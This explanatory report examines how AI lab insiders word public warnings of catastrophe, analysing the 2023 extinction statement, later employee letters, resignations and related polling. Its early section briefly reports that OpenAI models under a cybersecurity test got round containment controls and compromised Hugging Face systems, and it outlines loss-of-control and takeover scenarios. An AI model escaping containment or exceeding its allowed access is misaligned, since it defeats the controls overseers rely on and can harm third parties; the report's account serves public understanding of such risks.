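# How AI lab insiders word their public warnings of catastrophe: urgency, length and the line people remember

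## Who gives these warnings and what choices the wording involves

Since 2023, researchers and executives at the companies that build the most capable AI systems have warned in public that the technology could kill everyone or slip out of human control. Some signed a joint one-sentence statement. Others resigned and explained why on X (formerly Twitter), and a few wrote essays thousands of words long. These warnings often make much the same claim, but their wording and what happens after them vary widely.

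### The companies and what their staff fear

A frontier lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its day. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer by computing power, as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An insider works at a frontier lab or has recently left one. Authors who have never worked at one are outsiders, even if they are experts.

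Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* explains in plain terms the roughly three kinds of catastrophe that insiders fear. The easiest to picture is misuse, in which a person with bad intentions uses AI to design a biological weapon or cripple critical infrastructure, and the system follows the instructions.

Loss of control does not require anyone to intend harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, define it as AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". They judged, from evidence published before December 2025, that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. Hall recounts in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that in July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing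 a cybersecurity test got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Nothing in that account suggests that people had lost the means of stopping the models, so the breach does not meet the definition, but it made loss of control much easier to explain.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing more and more of the work of building their own, more capable successors. The worry is that this could happen faster than people can follow and produce superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field) before anyone has learned to control it.

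The terms used for AI disasters differ in scope, and some are ambiguous. Extinction risk is the chance that all humans die. Existential risk also includes futures where people survive but permanently lose control or any decent prospects. Insiders call their personal estimates p(doom), where "doom" may mean either. "Catastrophic" can mean something far smaller. The California law applies it to a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of damage. Reporters can also describe the same estimate differently. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, gave odds of 10 to 20 percent, which Axios reports as the odds of human extinction and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports as the odds of "AI-driven catastrophe".

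### Why an insider gets a different hearing

An insider may know things that nobody outside can look up. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind based their case on this in June 2024, in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They argued that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how large the risks are, and that the companies have only weak obligations to share it. Bengio and colleagues likewise note that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary. Readers can check the published evidence an outsider argues from, but they have to wonder what an insider has seen.

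An insider's warning is weakest on evidence, because the writer usually can't show it. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained on the day the whistleblowers' letter appeared that the signers "aren't offering many details". The complaint is fair but incomplete, because the signers were protesting against the confidentiality agreements that kept them quiet.

Insiders also have more to lose. TIME reported that breaking a company's rule of silence could put vested equity (shares an employee has already earned) at risk. All four signers then working at OpenAI withheld their names, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to give his. California's law now forbids frontier developers from retaliating against employees for certain disclosures. But its new protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical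 safety incidents, and only when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone with the relevant authority inside the company, rather than posting publicly on a site such as X.

Employees who publicly endorse a resigning colleague's warning still have jobs to lose, whereas the colleague has already given theirs up. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, people who left earlier had given similar warnings, but the new element in September 2026 was that key staff still at Anthropic endorsed one.

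Chief executives know a great deal but give up little by warning, and some listeners suspect they gain by it. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports a Politico poll of over 2,000 adults in which 26 percent took AI leaders' warnings of existential risk for a marketing stunt. That share is smaller than the industry's reputation might suggest, since only 27 percent of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, according to the Bentley-Gallup survey in Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Perhaps distrust also makes the warnings more believable, because someone who already thinks a company reckless may believe its chief executive's admission of danger.

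The speaker's standing alone does not persuade every audience, though. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) describes messages the firm tested on groups of conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. The first script asked them to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, the firm replaced the three men with an account of the Hugging Face breach, and the new script had a sizable persuasive effect. These were focus groups, and the firm also changed other parts of the script, adding an admission that the whole thing sounds like science fiction, so the tests can't show how much of the effect came from replacing the men with the breach. Still, most participants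 had never heard of the breach, and many were horrified.

Someone can also know how to build a model without knowing what its misbehaviour means. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the incidents so far "have generally been security incidents", which people in his field have practice handling. He admitted that alignment, making a model's behaviour and apparent objectives match what people want, looks much harder.

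### Nine features of a warning

Here is a short warning, invented for illustration, from an imaginary employee:

> I work at an AI company, and I put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at about 10 percent. Governments should require outside tests before any company trains a more capable system.

Nine features are enough to describe it, and they will do for the real ones as well.

| Feature | What it covers | In the invented warning |
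|---|---|---|
| Lede | The opening sentence or paragraph, often the only part people read or quote | The writer's job, then everyone's death |
| Length | From one sentence to a long essay | 35 words |
| Outcome named | What happens if things go wrong | Everyone dies |
| Probability | How likely, in a number or a word | About 10 percent |
| Date | By when | Within ten years |
| Hedges | Words or clauses that limit the claim | "I put", "about", and the percentage itself |
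| Call to action | Who should do what | Governments should require outside tests |
| Messenger | Who is speaking, and from what position | A serving employee |
| What the messenger gives up | Job, money, standing, future work | Nothing yet; possibly the job |

Framing is the choice of what to put first, stress, compare with and leave out, as distinct from what the message claims. So it ought to be possible to reword the warning and leave the claim alone. As alarm (also invented):

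> I help build AI, and it could kill everyone within ten years, including you and your children. I put the odds at one in ten. Governments must make every company undergo outside tests before it trains anything stronger.

And as caution (invented again):

> I expect AI to do more good than harm. But based on my work at an AI company, I think there is very roughly a 10 percent chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years, though colleagues I respect put it lower. So it seems prudent for governments to require outside tests before any company trains a more capable system.

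Both versions give the same outcome, number, date and request. The alarm mentions killing at its third word, while the cautious version doesn't mention "extinction" until its twenty-seventh, after a reassurance and just before a mention of colleagues who disagree. The cautious version also replaces "must force" with "seems prudent".

Real rewrites are rarely this careful. Shortening the warning again to "AI will kill us all" removes the one-in-ten chance, which makes it a different claim. Someone who objects to that claim may not object to its tone.

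Giving a percentage can also cause misunderstanding. A 10 percent chance of extinction is strictly a hedge, since it leaves a 90 percent chance of something else. Axios observes that people inside a lab can use the figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but people outside hear it as they would hear the same odds from Boeing's head of safety about the next generation of aircraft.

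Companies also have a legal reason to choose their words carefully. California prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer that breaks this rule faces a penalty of up to $1 million.

### Reach, belief, memory and action

People who ask whether a warning "worked" may mean any of four things. Reach is how many times it appeared on screens. Belief is whether people who came across it now think differently. Memory is what they can still repeat later, and whether they remember who said it. Action is what they do in response, from writing to a legislator to changing jobs.

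Reporters tend to start with reach because it comes with a public number, but on X that number means less than it appears to. According to X's *About view counts*, any logged-in user who views a post anywhere on the site adds to the count, whether or not they follow the author. Repeat views count, so one person who looks on a computer and then on a phone adds two. Authors' views of their own posts count too. X does not specify how long a post must stay on the screen. In December 2022 Elon Musk, the site's owner, corrected its description of views with the words "Meant to say impressions", in a post that Kapwing's *How to See Twitter View Count and What It Means* reproduces. An impression is one display of a post, even to a user who scrolls straight past.

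The count can also be too low, because it doesn't include people who read the warning as an embedded post in a news article.

Jacob Coxon's resignation thread of September 2026 passed 100 million views, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's resignation post in 2024. These figures show that X displayed Coxon's thread far more often. Lichtenberg, who makes the comparison, cautions that this reach is not in itself evidence that Coxon's claim is more credible. But Lichtenberg also writes of "over 100 million accounts on X" sending a message about public opinion. This confuses views with accounts, and people who were shown the post did not necessarily agree with it.

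To measure belief, researchers have to ask people, preferably putting the same questions to the same people before and after they hear a warning. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports such a survey of 89 people who attended a Harvard talk and discussion about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterwards, their median estimate of the probability of existential risk from advanced AI was 70 percent. That figure alone would show very little about the event's effect, since an event with that title probably draws people who are already worried. Researchers need each person's earlier answer to measure any change. Memory is even harder to study, because researchers must come back after a delay, and by then a reader may remember the phrase but not the percentage.

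People can think AI is likely to end humanity without making it a political priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, presents a survey of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June 2026. In it, 27 percent called it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent listed AI among their top two issues. Engagious also found in its first round that people supported six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so someone who only wants to get a law passed might not need to mention extinction.

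### Alarm against caution

Warnings are hard to word because a choice that helps with one effect can hurt another. Plain alarm gets attention but can reduce trust. Participants in the first Engagious round took talk of future catastrophe for conjecture. The theme itself may also put people off. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a message test with 1,063 respondents in which existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising people in every demographic group, while jobs and children did best. This result is more about subject than tone, but a writer warning of extinction can hardly choose another subject.

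Careful wording protects trust, but readers may skip it. Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks" but were improving in relevant areas. They hedged in both directions and stayed close to the evidence they had, though the sentence would probably not work as a slogan.

It is unclear how steep the trade-off is. Lichtenberg calls Leike's 2024 post nearly identical to Coxon's and attributes the difference in reach to timing, above all to the public already being angry about data centres and electricity bills. If that is right, wording explains less of the difference than its critics and admirers suppose. Insiders may also be able to avoid part of the trade-off by describing something that has already happened, such as the Hugging Face breach, since they can then be blunt without asking readers to trust a prediction. But a confidentiality agreement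 can stop them from giving such details.

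## Signed statements: one sentence in 2023, a policy letter in 2026

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence warning of 22 words with a long list of signatures. It read, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signers. They included the chief executives of three leading labs: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also lists two co-founders of xAI, Congressman Ted Lieu, and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist.

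Few people at the leading labs had signed the March 2023 letter, which came mainly from outsiders and asked for a six-month pause in building larger models. Altman had faulted it for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) pointed out that the new 22-word statement hardly has room for more nuance, but it no longer calls for a pause.

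### The sentence phrase by phrase

To mitigate a risk is to reduce it, so a signer didn't have to believe that anyone could eliminate the risk, or agree with the other signers about how to reduce it. Altman already favoured government licences for the largest models and an international agency like the one for nuclear energy, but someone who opposed both could still sign.

"The risk of extinction from AI" is the blunt part of the 2023 statement. Extinction is the worst outcome it could name and the easiest to understand, and it is the fifth word. But the phrase gives no probability or date, so a researcher who puts the chance at 1 percent this century can sign next to one who puts it at 50 percent this decade. It also covers any route to extinction without describing one. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) recounts that the organisers had earlier published an account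 of several routes, based on the views of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. These included a malicious person giving an AI a harmful instruction and an AI pursuing a goal that people had specified badly.

"A global priority" is the entire call to action. The "a" leaves room for other priorities, and "global" covers everyone without naming anyone in particular. DW noted that the signers had not said who should be responsible.

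"Alongside" is the most ambiguous word of the 22. It could mean that the risk from AI belongs on the same list as pandemics and nuclear war, or that it deserves equal weight. The organisers encouraged the stronger reading in the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". Roose paraphrased the sentence as "on a par".

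The comparison to nuclear war saves a lot of explaining because readers already know what a nuclear war is. It is also the sentence's only hint of efficacy, the belief that a response exists and works. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, argued in the press release that countries had successfully cooperated to reduce the nuclear risk and should make the same effort for AI. That history isn't in the sentence, so readers have to supply it themselves.

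### Why one sentence, and what it cost the signers

Hendrycks told Roose that he had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because a menu dilutes the message. Meyer reports that he also told Fortune that with a longer text, "people might object to small details". Such objections can add up. If each of ten clauses put off a different 5 percent of the people otherwise willing to sign, half of them would not sign.

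The organisers also wanted to create "common knowledge", as they put it in their preamble. This requires people not only to share a belief privately but also to know that the others share it. Hendrycks thought even AI researchers wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", because so many worried people kept quiet. A public list of names corrects that mistake, but only if everyone on it has signed the same words.

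The statement was also short enough for newspapers to print whole, so no editor had to pick a line from it. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted all 22 words to the European Parliament (*2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). The 78-word preamble was quoted less widely. It opens by acknowledging "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI", but neither Roose nor Meyer quoted it. This was unlucky for the organisers, because critics such as the linguist Emily Bender were complaining that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing.

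A more awkward complaint was that signing required no action. Meyer suspected that the lack of detail attracted lab leaders such as Altman and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, because the sentence makes their technology sound powerful without committing them to anything that might limit them later. Hendrycks replied that he hoped the statement would inspire "additional thought on policies that could actually reduce these risks". A week later, *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, from his organisation, the Center for AI Safety, described the Center's support for proposals from the AI ethics community, such as making developers legally liable for harms and ensuring that people can override an AI system's decisions.

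That answers the complaint for the organisers but not for the signers, because none of it committed them to anything. DW mentions that Altman had recently threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over a planned AI law, before partly backing down. Evidently a chief executive can want regulation in general and still object to a particular law. Even so, signing carried some risk for the heads of labs. They had endorsed the claim that their own work might kill everyone, and anyone can quote it back to them. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out", and a list of names can serve that purpose without proposing a policy.

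### What Americans made of it

Within days, the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed American adults about the sentence. The survey, run on 2 and 3 June 2023, used answers from 2,407 adults on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and adjusted the results to match the US population on age, sex, race, income, education, party and state. Respondents read the sentence and said how far they agreed or disagreed with it and how far they supported or opposed it. The researchers varied which question came first.

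An estimated 59 percent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed. On a separate question about whether they supported it, 58 percent did and 22 percent were opposed. Adults under 25 were the most opposed age group, though a majority of them were still in favour.

In the same survey, though, 68 percent said that in daily life they worried about AI's negative effects only a little, if at all. Rethink Priorities warned that people who agree with the sentence may not support policies that would actually give AI the same priority as pandemics. The survey had no comparison group reading a longer or milder text, so it can't show whether brevity or the word "extinction" persuaded anyone.

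The researchers also asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15 percent, the mean was 26 percent and the most common answer was about 1 percent. In an earlier survey that offered verbal options instead of percentages, 66 percent chose "not at all likely". People seem not to have had a settled number in mind, and the mean is the least typical of the three figures to cite as what Americans believe.

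The follow-up survey is more useful to anyone drafting a warning. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* surveyed 1,101 new respondents, asked them to explain their answers, and sorted the explanations from the 342 who disagreed into themes. An explanation could count under more than one theme.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
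| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of causing harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

So the comparison provoked more objections than the extinction claim did. Many respondents took "alongside" to mean "as bad as" and disagreed with that ("It's not nuclear war bad", one wrote). Some might have accepted that AI is dangerous if nobody had asked them to rank it. But the 36 percent comes to only about one in nine of everyone surveyed, and people don't always know why they hold an opinion. Rethink Priorities said there might be a backlash against such comparisons but did not claim to have found one.

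Many of those who named a more important problem named climate change, which the statement leaves out. Among the younger half of the objectors, 43.3 percent said that other problems mattered more, against 27.8 percent of the older half. One complaint is that the omission made the statement seem right-wing and put climate-minded readers on the defensive. Adding climate change might have repelled conservatives instead, and perhaps also environmentalists who saw the comparison as belittling their cause. The words "such as" leave room for climate change, and one of the signers was Bill McKibben, a prominent environmentalist. When Meyer asked why he signed, McKibben recalled watching the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one of these problems in time. Rethink Priorities suggested experiments comparing messages that do and don't mention other causes, which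 would be a better guide than guesswork.

### Two letters that asked for something

Lab staff have since signed two longer texts, each with a specific request. The first was *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the whistleblowers' letter of June 2024. The second was *Pacing the Frontier*, which more than 1,100 lab employees signed on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The blogger thezvi reprinted all of it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

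| | 2023 statement | *A Right to Warn* (2024) | *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 22 words | About 530 words | 157 words |
| Lede | The whole statement | AI's potential for "unprecedented benefits" | AI "could help create a dramatically better future" |
| "Extinction" | 5th word | 63rd word | Absent |
| Who should act | Unspecified | AI companies | The US government |
| Request | Make the risk a global priority | Four commitments on employees' freedom to speak | Support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development |
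| Signatories | More than 350, from labs and elsewhere | 13 current and former lab staff, 6 of them anonymous | 1,134 lab staff on the first day, 267 of them anonymous |
| Words in headlines | "Risk of extinction" | "Human extinction" | "Slow", "deliberately pace" |

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* devotes nearly half its text to four demands. The signers wanted companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to stop threatening critics' vested equity. They asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also wanted the freedom to raise concerns in public, provided they protected trade secrets. The fourth demand was that companies not punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. The letter contains no plan for preventing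 extinction, which it mentions once, after inequality and misinformation, and qualifies with "potentially".

Headlines about the right-to-warn letter emphasized human extinction. VentureBeat wrote that the researchers were calling for a right to warn "to avert human extinction". Insurance Business ran the headline *Experts warn of 'human extinction' if risks of AI ignored* and put retaliation against employees in the line underneath. The Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2024) began with "grave risks to humanity" before describing the changes the signers wanted. None of these headlines is false, but a reader who saw only the one in Insurance Business would not have guessed that the letter was about employment terms. The letter opened with AI's benefits, which none of the headlines mentioned.

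The letter's length allowed it to be more precise. An employee can hold a company to a promise about non-disparagement agreements, but it's hard to say what would count as breaking the 2023 statement. The letter was also detailed enough to submit to a legislature, and William Saunders, one of the signers, attached it in full to his Senate testimony that September. Saunders (2024) told senators he had resigned from OpenAI because he had "lost faith" that companies like it would make responsible decisions by themselves.

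The same detail made the letter harder to understand. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders had to explain that confidential information covers anything non-public about a company, while trade secrets are things a competitor could use. The fourth demand makes little sense without that distinction. It's hard to credit the letter with the most visible concession on its subject. According to TechRepublic, Altman had said on 18 May, more than two weeks before the letter appeared, that he was "embarrassed" by OpenAI's power to withdraw vested equity and would change the agreement.

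### "Pace" instead of "pause"

*Pacing the Frontier* is less than a third as long as the 2024 letter but still lays out an argument. AI companies think they may be close to automating AI research. Progress could then accelerate until nobody understands or controls the results. Society may therefore need to buy time, but competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the means to slow everyone together. So the signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those means. Unlike the 2023 sentence, the letter explains why people who fear the technology don't just stop building it.

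The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. thezvi considers this the letter's cleverest move, along with choosing "pace" over "pause" or "slowdown" and not spelling out the threat to human survival. People could sign without agreeing on how bad things might get or when to act, and they did disagree. One OpenAI signer, Leo Gao, wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". Another, who goes by viemccoy, wrote "I'm not in favor of stopping". The website published such comments next to the names, so the shared text could stay short and cautious while individuals said what they liked.

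Many more insiders signed this letter than either earlier text. The first day's list, which the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*, had 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. So did Neel Nanda and Daniel Ziegler, who had both signed the 2024 letter. By early August, Willison (2026) was quoting a total of 1,324. The signers were still a small share of the workforce. In a count that thezvi reproduces, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn, they made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic, 3.3 percent of OpenAI and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind.

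Under a quarter of the first-day signers were anonymous, compared with nearly half in 2024. One likely reason is that their employers approved. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The old complaint that signers risked nothing therefore applies to this letter too, even though it contains a policy request. Signing was risky in 2024 because the signers demanded something of their own employers, whereas in 2026 they directed the demand at Washington.

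Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an outsider group that takes a very dark view of the risk, went through the letter clause by clause and called it "softpedaling". He compared its opening to engineers announcing that better commutes are "not guaranteed" when they disagree about whether a bridge has a 2 to 20 percent chance of collapsing or one above 90 percent. He also thought the public would take "emerging risks" to mean recent security breaches, while signers could privately mean machines replacing humanity. In his version, society "may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Still, he called the letter's sentence about losing control "solid" and was glad the letter existed.

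thezvi agreed that Soares' wording was better but thought "stop" would have lost a lot of signatures, and said that the phrase about emerging risks was "maximally ambiguous on purpose". Nobody circulated the blunter text, so this is a guess. The comments from signers make it a fairly good one, since at least some of them had said outright that they didn't want to stop.

Press coverage only partly preserved the letter's careful use of "pace". Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) kept the signers' phrase. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) changed the verb but got the request right. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* turned a request to prepare for a possible slowdown into a demand for one, although the article itself was accurate.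 Notebookcheck also described the 157-word letter as "a single sentence", apparently counting only the 27 words that contain the request.

A bigger weakness is that the letter contains little that a willing official could agree to. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, called the language "careful and slightly vague", and the signers did not specify which tools they wanted or what would trigger their use. One reader of thezvi's post doubted that the letter would change US policy at all, arguing that employees' letters tend to work when they put pressure on the employees' own management. Another, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, found such letters very useful because officials know they lack expertise, and a credible public signal makes it easier for them to justify acting.

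Officials may also struggle to tell how much the signers want. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic who signed, wrote in September that many AI developers' staff "desperately want to slow down", and that this "was the intent of this open letter". Both may be right about the people they know. The letter was worded so that either group could sign it, so the signature count can't show which is larger.

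## Three departures: Hinton in 2023, Leike in 2024, Sharma in February 2026

Someone who resigns can accuse whom they like, at whatever length they want, without having to agree a text with a thousand colleagues. Geoffrey Hinton, Jan Leike and Mrinank Sharma each gave a warning when he left a leading AI company. Hinton talked to a newspaper, Leike posted a thread on X and Sharma published a letter with footnotes.

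### Hinton lets a reporter write it

Metz's *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead* broke the news of Hinton's departure in the New York Times on 1 May 2023. The headline doesn't specify the danger, but its opening nickname identifies Hinton as someone who helped create the technology he is warning about. He had a good claim to the nickname. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*, he and his colleagues proposed backpropagation, a method for training neural networks, in the 1980s, and he later shared the Turing Award, computing's equivalent of a Nobel.

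Hinton objected to the article the same day. In a 41-word tweet that Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* (2023) reproduces, he complained that Metz "implies that I left Google so that I could criticize Google". He wrote that he had actually left to talk about AI's dangers without considering the effect on Google, which had "acted very responsibly". An interview gives a warning the authority of a major newspaper, but the reporter chooses how to explain the departure.

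Hinton also gave up less by leaving than the story suggests. He was 75, the job was part-time, and Google had bought his company for $44 million ten years earlier. In December 2025 he told Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that he had always planned to retire at 75 and had timed his exit so that he could speak freely to the Times. He wanted to discuss safety without worrying about Google's business, and he said in an interview quoted by Taylor (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*, that "as long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that".

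Hinton talked about many dangers that week, from fake videos to machines that manipulate people, so each outlet could choose what to emphasize. On the first day, Fortune (2023) focused on regret, reporting that Hinton regretted his life's work because of how people could misuse AI, and that he found it hard to see how to stop "the bad actors". This slightly overstated his regret. Smithsonian Magazine, following Metz, wrote that he "partly" regretted his work, and *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets* likewise attributed the feeling to "part of him". Hinton later told Zhao that he felt no guilt, would make the same choices again with the same knowledge, and had probably brought AI forward by only "a week or two".

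Taylor's headline the next day described a "nightmare scenario" in which AI sets itself objectives such as gaining power. It left out Hinton's hedge that this was "just a kind of worst-case scenario", and that the scenario began with someone like Vladimir Putin deciding to let robots create their own subgoals. PC Gamer's *'Godfather of Deep Learning' quits Google and warns of AI dangers* used a calmer line, that companies shouldn't scale AI up further until they understand whether they can control it.

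The emphasis on regret and bad actors probably obscured the point Hinton most wanted to make. He told Zhao that misuse was the more urgent problem, but that he had spoken up about superintelligent AI taking control because people didn't seem to understand that risk. He gave this account two and a half years later, when his memory of his motives may have changed, but in the week he left he had also told CNN that he wanted to "blow the whistle" about "how we stop these things getting control over us". A quotation about bad actors is easier to follow because the idea of a dangerous invention in the wrong hands is familiar, but it leaves readers thinking about the people who might misuse AI.

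Hinton was honest that his call to action was weak. He told people to be frightened but gave them nothing to do about it. In remarks reported by MIT Sloan, he said he wished he had "a nice, simple solution" to offer, but he had none. He hadn't signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, although the line in PC Gamer's headline sounds like a demand to halt, because he didn't think the United States should stop while countries such as China carried on.

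### How 10 to 20 percent became Hinton's number

People now usually cite Hinton's warning with a probability, although he didn't give one when he left. CBS News had asked him that March about the chance of AI wiping out humanity, and he answered, "It's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say." Lichtenberg places the odds of 10 to 20 percent in the May 2023 interview, but Hinton appears to have given that figure later.

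By the end of 2024, Hinton had told BBC Radio 4 that he was raising his earlier estimate of a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, according to Macao News' *AI’s ‘godfather’ thinks a catastrophe in next 30 years has become more likely* (2024). In a 2025 television interview, quoted in Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, he put the chance at "sort of 10% to 20%" and called this a "wild guess". He was confident about a much wider range, saying the chance is very likely above 1 percent and below 99 percent.

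The 10 to 20 percent figure may not be Hinton's own view. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page supporting the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes him in 2024 as thinking that the risk is "more than 50 percent". The quotation omits his explanation that he doesn't usually give that figure because other people think the risk is lower, and that 10 to 20 percent takes their opinions into account. Adjusting an estimate towards informed people who disagree is reasonable, but it means that campaigners and newspapers can quote him accurately and still report very different figures.

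The outcome attached to Hinton's odds also varies. In the 2025 interview, he was giving the odds that AI will "take over", which people might survive. Axios later changed the outcome to human extinction, and two weeks after that Scribner (2026), also writing for Axios, changed it to "societal collapse" in *Enough predictions*.

A numerical estimate is easier to repeat than its hedges. Hinton appeared on the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September 2026, in the week of Jacob Coxon's resignation. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Business Insider's coverage, he called 10 percent a not unreasonable estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone, but added that nobody really knows how to estimate it. The presenter was still astonished. The report's headline included the 10 percent and a denial of alarmism, but left out his caveat.

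Two weeks later Jensen Huang attacked the figure on a New York Times podcast. Huang has an interest in the matter because he runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies depend on. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he said, as Scribner reports. He was right on that narrow point, which Hinton had already conceded. In August Hinton had again told an interviewer that such estimates were a wild guess, because there isn't enough evidence to calculate precise probabilities.

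Hinton replied in the Guardian in October. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports that he denied predicting anything specific and compared his figure to a 10 percent chance of a bus crashing: "you wouldn't get on the bus". A rough number can still be useful in this case, because a passenger would stay off at 2 percent too. But people given that figure for a bus would assume that someone had counted crashes, and they could easily skip the bus. Huang thinks that AI will create jobs and benefit society, so in his view staying off would mean giving up a lot.

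"A serious risk" would have been closer to what Hinton says he meant, but interviewers probably wouldn't still be asking him about it years later. By then he also had a specific request. On the day the Guardian interview appeared, he joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international body to set containment standards for AI models capable of hacking and to record containment failures. Constantin covers the request, but the headline is about the alien beings.

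### Leike's thread about his employer

Jan Leike led alignment at OpenAI and, with Ilya Sutskever, ran its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people. On 17 May 2024, a few days after Sutskever resigned, Leike explained his own resignation in a series of posts on X. He wrote that he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place to do this research, but that he had disagreed with its leaders about "core priorities" for some time, until they reached a "breaking point". His most widely quoted line was that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

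Fortune (2024) and the Associated Press story carried by Editor & Publisher both put this line from Leike in their opening sentences. Fast Company Middle East's *Former OpenAI leader blasts company for ignoring ‘safety culture’* put half of it in the headline and the rest directly below. The headline slightly overstated his claim, since something can take a back seat without being ignored. Almost every outlet had given Hinton's interview a different headline. Leike wrote his own text, and these three outlets all chose the same sentence from it.

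The line is a fair summary of his complaint about OpenAI but a poor summary of why he was worried. He called leaving one of the hardest things he had ever done, because he thought people urgently needed a way to "steer and control AI systems much smarter than us". Someone who read only the quoted line would have learned that a manager thought his company was neglecting safety, which could be a complaint about almost any manufacturer. The word "safety" makes this worse, because outside the labs it suggests protecting customers. *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* (Landymore, 2026), for example, paraphrased a similar charge from another former member of the Superalignment team as putting new products ahead of "user safety".

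Leike gave no probability of disaster and no date. His tone was serious but restrained, and he directed his request at OpenAI, which he thought was "long overdue in getting incredibly serious" about AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work). OpenAI's staff and directors could do more about that than outsiders could, and they would have to take a position on the subject he had picked.

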